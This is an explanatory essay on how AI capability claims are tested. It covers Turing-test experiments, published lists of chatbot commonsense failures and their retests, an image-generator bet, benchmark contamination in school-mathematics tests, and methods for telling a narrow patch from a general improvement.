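The warnings were partly wrong, however. Hofstadter expected tricks that worked on one narrow type of puzzle, but a general method succeeded, since the same kind of pretrained model also improved on many other language tasks. The models did get extra training on schemas, but most of what they had learned was broader. Passing a test that doesn't require common sense doesn't show that a system lacks it, either. The 2022 verdict was about the models of that time, and later models have to be tested separately.

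### Eugene Goostman

In June 2014, the organisers of an event marking sixty years since Turing's death announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. It had convinced 33 percent of the judges that it was human. Its developers presented it as a thirteen-year-old boy from Ukraine, which gave judges a reason to excuse its odd English and the gaps in its knowledge.

Marcus, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test* (2025), recalls asking the chatbot Goostman whether it read *The New Yorker*. It replied that it read so many books it didn't remember which ones. Most of its answers were ready-made, and when it couldn't handle a question, which was most of the time, it changed the subject, asked a question or made a joke. Marcus wrote in 2014 that the result showed how easily people can be fooled, and he thinks the program contributed nothing of lasting value to AI.

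The organisers had also misread Turing, treating his forecast of machines' progress as a pass mark. He predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of making the right identification after five minutes, as Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Rigorous Turing Test*.

### The experiment by Jones and Bergen

The experiment in which ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o was much more careful. Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen first released it in 2025. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), they recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each played eight rounds of up to five minutes, four as the interrogator and four as the human whom the interrogator had to tell from a machine. They analysed 1,023 games.

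A machine passed if interrogators did no better than chance at picking out the human. ELIZA was included as a check, because it too would have won about half of its games if interrogators had been clicking at random. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators took the machine for the human. LLaMa is a model from Meta.

| Machine | Students | Prolific participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
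| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona was a written instruction to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose it after trying five prompts and seven models. The models without it still received instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human, details of the game and some recent news, so the persona itself doubled GPT-4.5's score. Without it, neither GPT-4.5 nor LLaMa passed with the students.

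Jones and Bergen don't think that this undermines the result. They argue that every program needs some instructions, including ELIZA, and that developers could train a model to behave the same way without a prompt. That is a good answer to whether machines can pass for human, but a weaker one to how intelligent they are, because working out what will seem human to a stranger takes some intelligence, and the researchers did part of that work.

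They also argue that simple tricks can't explain the whole result, because a machine must seem more human than half of its human rivals to win half its games. But those rivals had no coaching, and Jones and Bergen acknowledge that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had received the same instructions, to play an introverted nineteen-year-old who uses slang.

Interrogators mostly looked for something other than intelligence. They made small talk in 61 percent of the games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. When they explained their choices, they most often cited the witness's writing style. One of the better reasons for judging a witness human was that it didn't know something. Interrogators who gave this reason tended to be right, because the language models knew too much. Some interrogators judged ELIZA human because they didn't think an AI would be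 so rude.

### Longer games and other languages

Critics complained that five minutes was too short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with games of exactly fifteen minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 with the same persona. Interrogators took GPT-5 for the human in 59 percent of games, LLaMa in 56 percent and ELIZA in 17 percent. All the participants came from Prolific this time. In the five-minute games, Prolific participants had taken LLaMa for the human 65 percent of the time and ELIZA 27 percent, so both did about ten points worse in the longer games. But interrogators still did no better than chance at telling the two language models from humans.

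Temtsin and colleagues got the opposite result at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. They set no time limit and compared the machine with men pretending to be women, as Turing had described. In 37 games with GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model older than GPT-4.5, only one participant mistook the machine for the human. They suggest that short time limits may explain why other models passed. The fifteen-minute games count against this explanation because the language models still passed, though by a narrower margin than GPT-4.5 had in five minutes. Temtsin and colleagues ask whether removing the limit would change the outcome. The difference between the models may matter just as much as the time limit.

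Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran the test in Finnish and predicted that the machine would fail, partly because models are trained on much less Finnish than English. They reduced their own part in shaping the persona by describing the experiment to the model and asking it to suggest a suitable prompt. The prompt described a Finn between 18 and 35 who writes in incomplete sentences and forgets details. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers.

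The machine, ChatGPT 5.2, passed. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer, but only two of the 23 interim judgments that relied on it were right. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but judges asked only about five questions on average. Thirty-six games are also too few to rule out that judges have a modest ability to spot the machine. Still, the result weakens the objection that models can pass only with a persona researchers wrote for them.

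### Did the Turing test measure intelligence?

People had good reasons to doubt the short version of the Turing test long before any language model passed it. ELIZA fooled some of its users in the 1960s, and in 1995 Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford wrote that passing the test was "not a sensible goal" for AI. Turing himself noticed that a machine much better than people at arithmetic would have to hide it, so a machine can also fail the test by being too capable. The equal scores of ELIZA and GPT-4o support these doubts. So it is fair to ask for a better test than a few minutes of chat with an untrained judge.

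Marcus goes further and calls the Turing test "a test of human gullibility". He points out that ELIZA beat ChatGPT when ChatGPT had no persona. But ELIZA beat only GPT-4o, by two percentage points, well within the range of chance. Gullibility alone also can't explain why interrogators picked the human over ELIZA in 77 percent of games but over GPT-4.5 with a persona in only 27 percent. GPT-4.5 had an ability that ELIZA lacked, even if that ability was imitation.

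Rapaport thinks it is a mistake to ask whether machines have passed "the" Turing test, since there are only various such tests, with different judges. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. A model that passes with a credulous judge, such as an ordinary user who chats with it and notices nothing strange, may fail with an incredulous one, such as an expert who looks for missing abilities. Rapaport compares this to a cooking competition, where a judge who hates blue cheese may mark down a dish that the others love. For him, whether a model passes matters less than whether people believe its answers. Someone who accepts the AI-written answer at the top of a Google search has already treated the AI like a knowledgeable person.

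The Turing test's weaknesses may come partly from later versions of it. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, argues that the usual criticisms, such as that the test encourages deception and is a bad benchmark, come largely from Weizenbaum's reinterpretation and are unfair to Turing. The interrogator in Turing's own example questions a writer closely about the wording of a sonnet, which is closer to aggressive probing than to small talk. Critics who want skilled judges and hard questions may be asking for a test closer to the one Turing had in mind.

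### How often can a critic ask for more?

Nobody can fully describe what makes human intelligence so flexible, so nobody can write a complete test of it in advance. Each test is a guess about what a machine couldn't do without that flexibility, and when a machine passes, we may learn that the guess was wrong. Deep Blue showed that a machine can win at chess without being able to do anything else, and the Winograd schemas showed that a program can choose the right noun for a pronoun without being able to explain the choice. It seems fair for critics to use what they learned from these results to ask for a harder test.

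"This machine is generally intelligent" is a claim about what the machine can do, and it doesn't become true because a critic once chose a poor test. People who complain about moving goalposts also treat general intelligence as a prize that a machine's makers have earned by meeting agreed terms, as if asking for a harder test were cheating, like changing the rules of a competition after somebody wins.

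Defenders can reply that this lets a critic keep asking for harder tests forever. If the critic answers every success by saying that the test must have left something out, no result could count against the critic's view. We would learn nothing about machines from that view, because the critic would say the same about a machine that could do everything a person can. People would fail by this rule too, since any test that a person passes has also left something out.

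In 2012, when no program was close to passing the Winograd challenge, the computer scientist Craig Boutilier asked its designers whether a passing result would be enough to convince them that a system was intelligent. Any critic who would say no shouldn't present the task as a test of intelligence, though it may be a good test of something narrower. If the critic would say yes, they have to accept the result when a machine passes, or else point out what was wrong with the test.

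Critics can revise their tests and still hold a view that evidence could refute, if they describe the new test before a machine takes it and say what result would change their minds. They should also lose some confidence each time they revise a test. Someone who has been wrong about several tasks in a row probably has a poor idea of what machines can't do, even if each test had a real flaw.

Marcus has partly met these conditions. In 2014 he proposed a "comprehension challenge", in which a program would watch a television show or video and answer questions about it, and he has said that he would be impressed by a machine that passed. In 2025 he was willing to bet that no current system would come close to human performance on a carefully built version. But he took little risk by proposing a test that nobody has fully built and that may be too expensive to run. He estimated that it might cost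 25 to 50 million dollars, partly because people write about popular shows within hours, so the examiners would need a constant supply of new questions.

### Moving the goalposts closer

Defenders can also change the standard by making a test easier after machines have failed it. The organisers of the Goostman event accepted a success rate of about 30 percent. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot competition that ran from 1991 to 2019, required a program to fool half the judges for its silver medal, and no program ever won that medal.

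By the same standard, an easier test can be fair if something other than the machine's failure gave reason to think the old one was too hard. The Loebner gold medal required a robot body, on the assumption that nothing can think without one. Dropping that requirement would make the test easier, but Turing had already explained in 1950 that he left bodies out to separate people's intellectual capacities from their physical ones. It would also be fair to lower the pass mark on the Winograd schemas from 100 percent to 95, since people don't get every question right. The 30 percent mark had no such justification, because it came from a misreading of Turing.

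Companies can have financial reasons to prefer a definition that is easier or harder to meet. Temtsin and colleagues mention that Microsoft and OpenAI disagreed about what "artificial general intelligence" meant in a contract worth 13 billion dollars.

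## What happened when published lists of failures were tried on later models?

In 2020 Marcus published two lists of questions that OpenAI's language models got wrong, the second with Davis. Later models got most of the retested questions right in 2022 and all of them in 2023. Alexander also won a bet that image generators would overcome a similar weakness. But the retests of language models were small and informal, and the way people chose the questions made the improvement look larger than it was.

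### Marcus's GPT-2 prompts

GPT-2 could only continue a text, so Marcus typed the start of a passage and looked at what came next. When he described putting two trophies on a table and then adding another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. It counted 24 cookies when he described putting one on each of four plates.

In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, Marcus treated the model as a test of the idea, associated with the philosopher John Locke, that a mind can learn nearly everything from experience. OpenAI had built almost no knowledge of language or the world into GPT-2 and trained it on text from eight million websites. Marcus took its failures as evidence that this much data was not enough, and concluded in January 2020 that it was time to consider "investing in different approaches".

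GPT-2's answers also varied widely between runs. Marcus described a man from Delphi, stated that Delphi is in Greece, and asked which language the man most likely spoke. Three runs gave Greek, Latin and Coptic Arabic. If he had tried only once, he might have recorded either a success or a failure.

GPT-3 came out later that year. An early retest on the forum LessWrong, *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, found that GPT-3 handled all of Marcus's old examples well. The tester had begun the prompt by describing a conversation with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who answers clearly and correctly even when the questions are silly.

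### Marcus and Davis's GPT-3 prompts

OpenAI had not given Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts for them. They published six of the failures in *GPT-3, Bloviator* in August 2020. In one, somebody with a bad cold accidentally pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer whose suit trousers are stained decides to wear a bathing suit to court, and a bailiff shows the lawyer in.

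GPT-3 did call the juice mixture safe when the testers put the question in a longer prompt that offered two answers. Marcus and Davis were unimpressed, because nobody can know in advance which wording will produce the right answer.

Marcus and Davis (2020), in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, released the results of all 157 tests, grading 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. They called these totals "essentially meaningless" because they had designed the prompts to be hard. They had also first tried the prompts on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped the ones it answered reasonably.

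Summers-Stay ran most of the prompts at two settings. At one, GPT-3 always produced its most probable continuation, and the other added some randomness. For two of the six published failures, the unpublished answer, from the other setting, was acceptable. One of these prompts described a dining table too wide for a doorway. The published answer was to saw the door in half, but the unpublished one was to take the table apart.

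### Alexander's retest

In June 2022 Alexander tried nine of the GPT-2 failures and all six of the published GPT-3 failures on an improved version of GPT-3. His post on Astral Codex Ten printed the old and new answers, including these:

| Prompt | Earlier model | Model in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Two trophies on a table, plus another | Five trophies (GPT-2) | Three |
| One cookie on each of four plates | 24 cookies (GPT-2) | 4 |
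| A table wider than the doorway | Cut the door in half (GPT-3) | Remove the table's legs |
| Keys left in a pub before going home | "On that old genie" in a tower in England (GPT-2) | In my purse |

Alexander counted between five and seven of the nine GPT-2 failures as fixed, depending on how strict one is. One doubtful case was "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent", which the new model completed with "Spanish". He defended this answer because an American writing for other Americans would be unlikely to boast of speaking fluent English. When he asked for the first language of someone who grew up in Trenton, the model answered English. It also correctly answered a reworded question about the keys.

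These examples show that some of the "failures" came from unclear instructions. But Alexander reworded the questions after seeing the wrong answers, which gave the model extra chances. Marcus and Davis had already objected to this practice.

On the six GPT-3 failures, Alexander gave the new model 4.5 points. It got four right and earned half a point on a question about a lawyer, because its answer at least reflected that a bathing suit is not normal court attire. It got no points for the sixth, in which Penny tells Janet not to buy Jack a top because he already has one, and the model added, "He will like a bottom."

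### Marcus's reply

Marcus answered the next day. He accepted that the model now got some of the examples right, and that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer any given question correctly. But he asked whether anyone would seriously claim that a model had solved any of the six classes of problem behind the examples: biological, physical, social and practical reasoning; keeping track of objects and people; and non sequiturs.

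Davis also found a new failure in GPT-3. Users had found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question improved GPT-3's score on some benchmarks. The first time Davis used the phrase, he asked when Sally's cow, which died yesterday, would be alive again. According to GPT-3's answer, someone must bury the cow and a new one takes nine months to be born, so the cow would be alive again in nine months at the earliest.

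It is hard to say when a model has solved a whole class of problems. If it gets 99 percent of physical reasoning questions right, someone who tries 300 of them in a day should still expect to find about three failures. Marcus's claim that he and Davis could still break the models could therefore be true even if the models had improved enormously. To find out whether a class of failure is going away, we need the failure rate on new questions, which a list of examples doesn't provide.

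Marcus then complained that OpenAI might have added his examples to its training data, which it kept secret. Alexander had tried to rule this out by checking each prompt against a similar one, and concluded that OpenAI had not added the examples by hand. But he didn't publish most of these checks, so readers can't judge how similar the prompts were.

The question about the table shows that a single right answer may not reveal whether a model understands the problem. In their 2020 article, Marcus and Davis said the natural solutions were to tip the table on its side or take off its legs. Two years later, the model told Alexander to remove the legs, and it told Davis and Marcus to turn the table sideways. It could have given these replies either because it had learned them from the article or because it understood tables.

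### Why retesting only failures is misleading

The best objection to Alexander's method came from Davis, who pointed out that Alexander had retested only the questions the old model got wrong. Such a test can find improvement but not decline, so it can make a model seem better even if it hasn't changed.

Suppose a model answers each of 100 prompts correctly 60 percent of the time. On the first run it gets about 60 right and 40 wrong. A critic publishes the 40 failures, and a year later somebody tries them again on the same model. It gets 60 percent of them right, which is 24, so its makers seem to have fixed more than half of the failures. But if the tester also repeated the 60 prompts it had got right, it would now get 40 percent of those wrong, which is also 24, and its total score would still be 60 out of 100.

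When an unchanged model is retested, its gains and losses match on average. If it answers each of *N* prompts correctly with probability *p*, it fails *N*(1 − *p*) of them the first time and gets *pN*(1 − *p*) of those right the second time. It also fails *pN*(1 − *p*) of the prompts it first got right. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

The size of the false gain depends on how much the answers vary. A model that always got the same 60 prompts right and the same 40 wrong would show no false gain. GPT-3 was consistent on some prompts but not others. In the results that Marcus and Davis released, 67 of the failures were on prompts that Summers-Stay had run at both settings, and in 22 of these cases GPT-3 had succeeded at the other setting. So changing the settings, but not the model, would have "fixed" about a third of these failures.

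We can use that figure as a rough check on Alexander's result. If a model no better than the old one had a one-in-three chance of correcting each old failure, it would correct at least four of six about one time in ten. So luck could have produced his score on the GPT-3 questions, though it probably wasn't the whole explanation.

### Running the whole list again

In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) reran the whole set on the improved GPT-3, using 80 prompts once each. The share of successes rose only from 45 to 50 percent, and failures fell from 45 to 40 percent. The improved model also failed a problem that GPT-3 had solved in 2020. Asked how many frogs are on a log if two of six leave and three others join, it answered five instead of seven.

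Davis and Marcus graded more strictly than Alexander, which explains part of the difference between their results. The model gave them nearly the same answer about the lawyer as it had given Alexander, but they marked it as a failure. They agreed that the new version gave far fewer bizarre answers and mostly kept to the subject, but in their totals they counted a sensible-sounding mistake the same as a ridiculous one.

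This comparison probably understates the improvement. The 45 percent for 2020 combines results from two settings. GPT-3 succeeded in 48 of 82 tests (59 percent) without randomness, but in only 23 of 75 (31 percent) with randomness. The 2022 run used a setting closer to the second one, with the same value for the main control on randomness. The success rate rose from 31 percent on those 75 tests to 50 percent in 2022.

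The list was also biased in the other direction, because Marcus and Davis had picked prompts that one version of GPT-3 failed. A different model will tend to do better on such a list even if it is no better in general, just as most students in a class would do better than a classmate on the exam questions that classmate did worst on.

### The GPT-4 retest

In 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, a reader of Alexander's post gave GPT-4 the same 15 questions and asked for short answers. It got all 15 right, including the question about Jack's top, which Marcus and Davis had taken from Eugene Charniak's 1972 doctoral thesis. Less than three years earlier, in 2020, Marcus and Davis had remarked that this question was still beyond AI language technology nearly fifty years after the thesis.

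This retest also left out the questions that earlier models had got right, so it could not show whether GPT-4 got any of those wrong. But regression to the mean can't explain a perfect score. If GPT-4 had only a one-in-three chance of correcting each failure, its chance of correcting all 15 would be about 1 in 14 million.

Contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies in a model's training data, is a more serious worry. The questions had been public for over two years. Marcus's essays give the wrong answers, so copying them would not by itself teach a model the right ones, but Marcus and Davis's comments explain several of the right answers and Alexander's post gives others. Someone reworded a couple of the questions and found that GPT-4 did just as well on them, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

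People discussing the result soon turned to a new failure, in which GPT-4 had misidentified the third word of a sentence. One of them admitted overlooking the mistake.

### The bet on image generators

Alexander's bet was a better experiment than the retests because he and his opponent agreed on the questions and the pass mark in advance. The bet concerned compositionality, the ability to combine parts as a description requires. In 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could usually draw the requested objects but often combined them wrongly. If a user asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut.

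Alexander expected "a few months of future research" to fix such problems. A reader called Vitor thought that truly solving them might require solving general intelligence, so the two bet 100 dollars. On 1 June 2025, they would have the best available image generator make ten pictures for each of five prompts. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

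Besides the astronaut and the fox, the prompts asked for these scenes:

- a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth
- a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball

Each picture also had to be in a particular style, such as stained glass or pixel art.

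After three months, Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that he had won. Google's Imagen refused to draw people, so he had asked for robots instead. He counted the cat, the llama and the basketball as correct, accepting a robot in a small hat as a farmer. Readers objected, and Surge AI, a company that pays people to judge the output of AI systems, asked ten raters to check. Nine accepted one of the cat pictures, but the ten split evenly over whether the best llama had a bell on its tail. None thought the robot looked like a farmer, and Alexander withdrew his claim.

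Other optimists were too early. Forecasters answering Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) gave a 90 percent chance that a model would satisfy Surge AI's founder, Edwin Chen, by the end of 2023, but none did. In January 2024 Surge AI found that DALL-E 3 drew the cat correctly in nine of ten pictures and the farmer in two, but never put the bell on the llama's tail or the key in the raven's mouth. All 50 of Midjourney's pictures failed.

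| Date | Image generator | Prompts met | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen (same claim) | 1 of 5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander |

The judges' standards affected the late results too. The LessWrong post *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave Imagen 3 four out of five. GPT-4o's result was clearer. It got all five right on the first try, according to Astral Codex Ten, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had clearly won. Alexander's original guess of a few months was wrong, but the bet gave him three years, which was just enough.

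Marcus accepted the result but not Alexander's claim that AI had mastered compositionality. He warned that developers can train for known prompts. He also asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times in a row. He found half a dozen clear failures in less than an hour.

In Marcus's own tests, GPT-4o also correctly drew a scene that was not among the five in the bet, a nightclub where a scientist held a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top of it. Marcus called GPT-4o markedly better than DALL-E 2. The improvement therefore went beyond the five prompts in the bet, though GPT-4o was still well short of mastery.

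Image generators have kept improving since then. In 2022 Marcus's standard example of a picture they got wrong was a horse riding an astronaut. In April 2026 Willison (2026) shared a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0 of a horse riding an astronaut riding a pelican riding a bicycle, with a police car chasing them. The astronaut has strangely flexible toes, and one good picture doesn't show how often the model fails.

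### Alexander's forecasts

Alexander also made five forecasts in June 2022, when he turned down Marcus's bet on GPT-4. In one of them, he gave a 97 percent chance that before 2030 there would be a language model based on deep learning (large neural networks) that Marcus would admit was significantly better than the best of 2022. Models have long since improved that much. But Marcus had said at the time, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift*, that he expected this too, so the forecast barely tested their disagreement.

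The second forecast gave a 66 percent chance that, also before 2030, such a model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning. Alexander suggested it might beat a ten-year-old on questions like Marcus's. GPT-4's score of 15 out of 15 suggests that the forecast will come true if it is judged on the published questions. If it is judged on new ones, the result depends on how many errors count as "few" and which count as embarrassing. Marcus complained that "deep-learning-based" was also vague, since it would include a system in which deep learning was only one of a dozen parts.

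Nobody can score the other three forecasts yet, because they are about the first machine that most people agree is AGI, and there is no such agreement. Alexander gave a 90 percent chance that it would descend from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3, 66 percent that it would also work without the hand-built symbolic reasoning that Marcus favours, and 40 percent that it would need no fundamentally new approach. Marcus accepted the last two as bets. He gave an 80 percent chance that AI would need symbolic reasoning and 90 percent that it would need a new approach.

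These are the forecasts they really disagreed on, and the disagreement could be hard to settle even after people agree that AGI exists. Marcus would count a system as a new approach if it had a memory for explicit statements and a language model was only one part of it. Someone else might call the same system a language model with a few additions.

### Did the models get better in general?

A model's failure on a particular example has been a poor guide to what later models could not do. Someone who concluded in January 2020 that a network trained to predict text would never count cookies on plates would have been wrong within two and a half years. Marcus can reply that he expected the kinds of failure to last, not the particular examples. His new image failures in 2025 supported him, but they involved harder pictures than the ones DALL-E 2 had failed to produce.

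The retests don't show why the failures disappeared. Alexander's 2022 post credited the models' larger size, but they had changed in other ways too. According to Marcus, the model Alexander tested that year was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. That training could explain some of the corrections without any better grasp of the world. When Marcus and Davis told the original GPT-3 that they had left their clothes at the dry cleaner's and asked where the clothes were, it continued, "I have a lot of clothes." That is a plausible way to continue a story, and to correct the failure a model may only need to learn that the user wants an answer.

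In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker doubted that each new model would avoid the blunders Marcus and Davis had found in the last one. He was wrong about the published questions. But he added that even if new models did avoid those blunders, this would not show that they were approaching general intelligence. A model could correct every published mistake of the one before and still do badly on unpublished questions, and the people who retested these lists tried very few of those.

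## How can a patch be told from a general improvement?

Usually only a chatbot's makers know how they corrected a failure, but outsiders can learn a good deal by checking what else changed. Suppose a chatbot says that "strawberry" contains two r's, a critic publishes the mistake, and the next version answers correctly. The makers could have done any of the following, from the narrowest correction to the broadest:

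| What the makers did | What else should improve |
|---|---|
| Wrote a rule for the question | Only wordings that trigger the rule |
| Added the failed question to the training data | The same question and close copies of it |
| Added thousands of similar examples | Counting letters in other words, but probably not other spelling tasks, such as writing a word backwards |
| Connected the model to a program that counts letters | Counting any letter in any word, even an invented one |
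| Changed the training method, for example by rewarding correct answers to problems with several steps | Sums, puzzles and other tasks with several steps |
| Trained a larger model | Many unrelated tasks, including recalling obscure facts |

A rule or a single added question is a patch. A larger model or a better training method should bring a general improvement, because neither is specific to counting the letters in "strawberry". Adding thousands of similar examples falls in between, because it corrects many letter counts that nobody had tested, but only within a kind of question the makers had in mind. If the makers connected the model to a letter-counting program, disconnecting it should make the model count as badly as before.

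New versions often combine several of these changes. The makers may train a larger model and also add the strawberry question to its training data, so the same release can contain both a patch and a general improvement.

### Skill and intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, distinguished skill at a task from intelligence, which he defined as how efficiently a system learns new skills across a range of tasks. By this definition, a system is more intelligent if it reaches the same skill with less built-in knowledge and less practice, or on tasks less like those it has practised. Chollet designed a set of puzzles called ARC to measure this.

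He pointed out that makers can produce skill at a task by supplying enough data or built-in knowledge. Suppose two people play a card game equally well, but one learned it in an evening and the other spent ten years on it with a book of winning moves. Watching them play won't show which one learns faster. To find out, we would need to know how much practice each had, or teach them both a new game.

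By this definition, a chatbot that counts letters properly after one explanation has shown more intelligence than one that needed 50,000 examples, even if both now score the same. But outsiders rarely know how much training a correction took.

It is also unclear how much prior learning to count when measuring how efficiently a system learns. A language model learns very inefficiently if we count all its training, because it has processed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Once trained, though, it can pick up some new tasks from a few examples in a prompt. People don't start from nothing either, since evolution has shaped their brains. Chollet's definition allows for built-in knowledge, but it is hard to compare what a baby inherits with a model's training data.

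### How to test a corrected chatbot

A tester who doesn't know what the makers did can still measure how far the correction reaches:

1. Write variant tests after the new version comes out. These are new questions that need the same ability as the failed one but differ in wording, names, numbers or setting. The makers can't have trained on questions that didn't exist yet. Some people should answer them too, to check that they are no harder than the original.
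2. Include variants for which the original's correct answer would be wrong. Otherwise a chatbot that has merely learned to repeat that answer will do well.
3. Test abilities that nobody had complained about.
4. Rerun questions that the old version got right, because retesting only failures hides backsliding.
5. Put every question to both versions several times, with the same settings and grading, and compare the gains.

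For example, suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to take the stairs or the lift to move a piano up one floor, and it recommends the stairs because one floor isn't far. A critic publishes a list of similar failures, and the makers release a new version. These invented scores show what a tester might find:

| Questions | Old version | After a patch | After a general improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
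| Published failures | 10% | 100% | 85% |
| New variants where the lift is right, such as moving a fridge | 30% | 45% | 80% |
| New variants where the stairs are right, such as carrying a violin | 85% | 60% | 88% |
| Unrelated tasks | 60% | 60% | 72% |
| Old successes | 95% | 91% | 96% |

On the published failures, the patched version looks better than the generally improved one. But it gets only 45 percent of the new lift questions right, and even that 15-point gain is misleading, because it now recommends the lift more often for everything, including violins. If the test has equal numbers of both kinds of variant, the patched version averages 52.5 percent, below the old version's 57.5. The generally improved version averages 84 percent and also does better on tasks unrelated to moving furniture.

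Small differences in such a table mean little. If each score came from 200 questions and was near 50 percent, a five-point gap between two versions could easily be due to chance, and only a gap of about ten points would be good evidence of a change.

If a company has withdrawn the old version, a tester can still compare the new version's scores on the published questions and on fresh ones. The two scores should be close after a general improvement, like the 85 and 80 in the example, but may be as far apart as 100 and 45 after a patch.

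### School mathematics

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, using GSM8K, a benchmark of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021. They suspected that models had learned some of the published problems, so they had people write 1,205 new ones, called GSM1k, without using language models, and initially kept them secret.

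The researchers tried to make the new problems as hard as the old ones from GSM8K. When people saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 22 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. People solved about as many new problems as old ones in 15 minutes. GPT-2 and another model did about equally well on both sets, and their training data was too old to include GSM8K problems.

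The worst of the later models scored 8 points lower on the new problems than on the old ones. Nearly every version of Phi and Mistral did worse on the new problems, but the best models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop. Even the models that dropped had learned more than a list of answers. Phi-2, a small model, lost 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems.

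Contamination explains some of the drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old problems, which suggests that the problems were in their training data, tended to have larger drops. But this relationship was modest, and one of the models with the largest drops did not assign the text an especially high probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers can also fit a model to a benchmark without training on its questions, for example by training on similar problems or by choosing the version that scores best on the benchmark.

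In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did better on the original problems than they typically did on the altered ones, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. For GPT-4o the drop was negligible. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) also tested models on altered GSM8K problems. It found that the small model Gemma 2 2B scored 6 points lower on them and GPT-4o about 1 point lower. Two other models did slightly better on the altered problems, so a drop of a point or two is weak evidence that a model was trained on the originals.

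Mirzadeh and colleagues also added irrelevant remarks to the problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185 instead of 190. Every model tested did worse with such remarks. The researchers concluded that the models were probably matching patterns from their training data and not really reasoning.

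The kiwi problems show a real weakness, but solving them also requires the ability to ignore a distracting remark, so failing them doesn't show that a model had memorised the original problems. GPT-4o's score stayed steady when the numbers were altered, which suggests that it had learned how to solve the original problems.

These benchmarks soon became too easy for comparing the best models, which scored over 95 percent on GSM8K by June 2024. A question about washing a car is a better test of newer models.

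### The car-wash question

On 15 February 2026, a Mastodon user posted that four chatbots had failed an easy question. He had told them that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. All four said to walk, although he would need the car there to wash it.

Four days later, Opper, a company that sells access to AI models, published results for 53 of them. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich reports that 11 models chose driving on the first try. When Opper asked each model ten more times, only five were right every time and 33 were never right. Of 10,000 people who answered the question, 71.5 percent chose driving. Perplexity's Sonar was right on the first try for a strange reason. It argued that walking burns calories and that producing food pollutes more than such a short drive. It made the same argument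 in all ten repeats, but concluded each time that the user should walk.

The makers had hardly any time to train on the question between the post and Opper's test. So Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which chose driving all ten times, probably answered it without a patch.

Users could correct weaker models themselves by adding instructions. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) set the distance at 100 metres instead of 50. Instructions to describe the situation, task, action and result, in that order, raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0 right answers out of 20 to 17. In all 17, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash. Telling the model about the user's car, including that it was parked in the driveway, produced only 6 right answers.

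Jo tested the instructions on this one question, so the result doesn't show whether they would help with others. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly 100 times out of 100 with the same approach, but only between 0 and 30 percent of the time when the approach was part of a working product's longer instructions.

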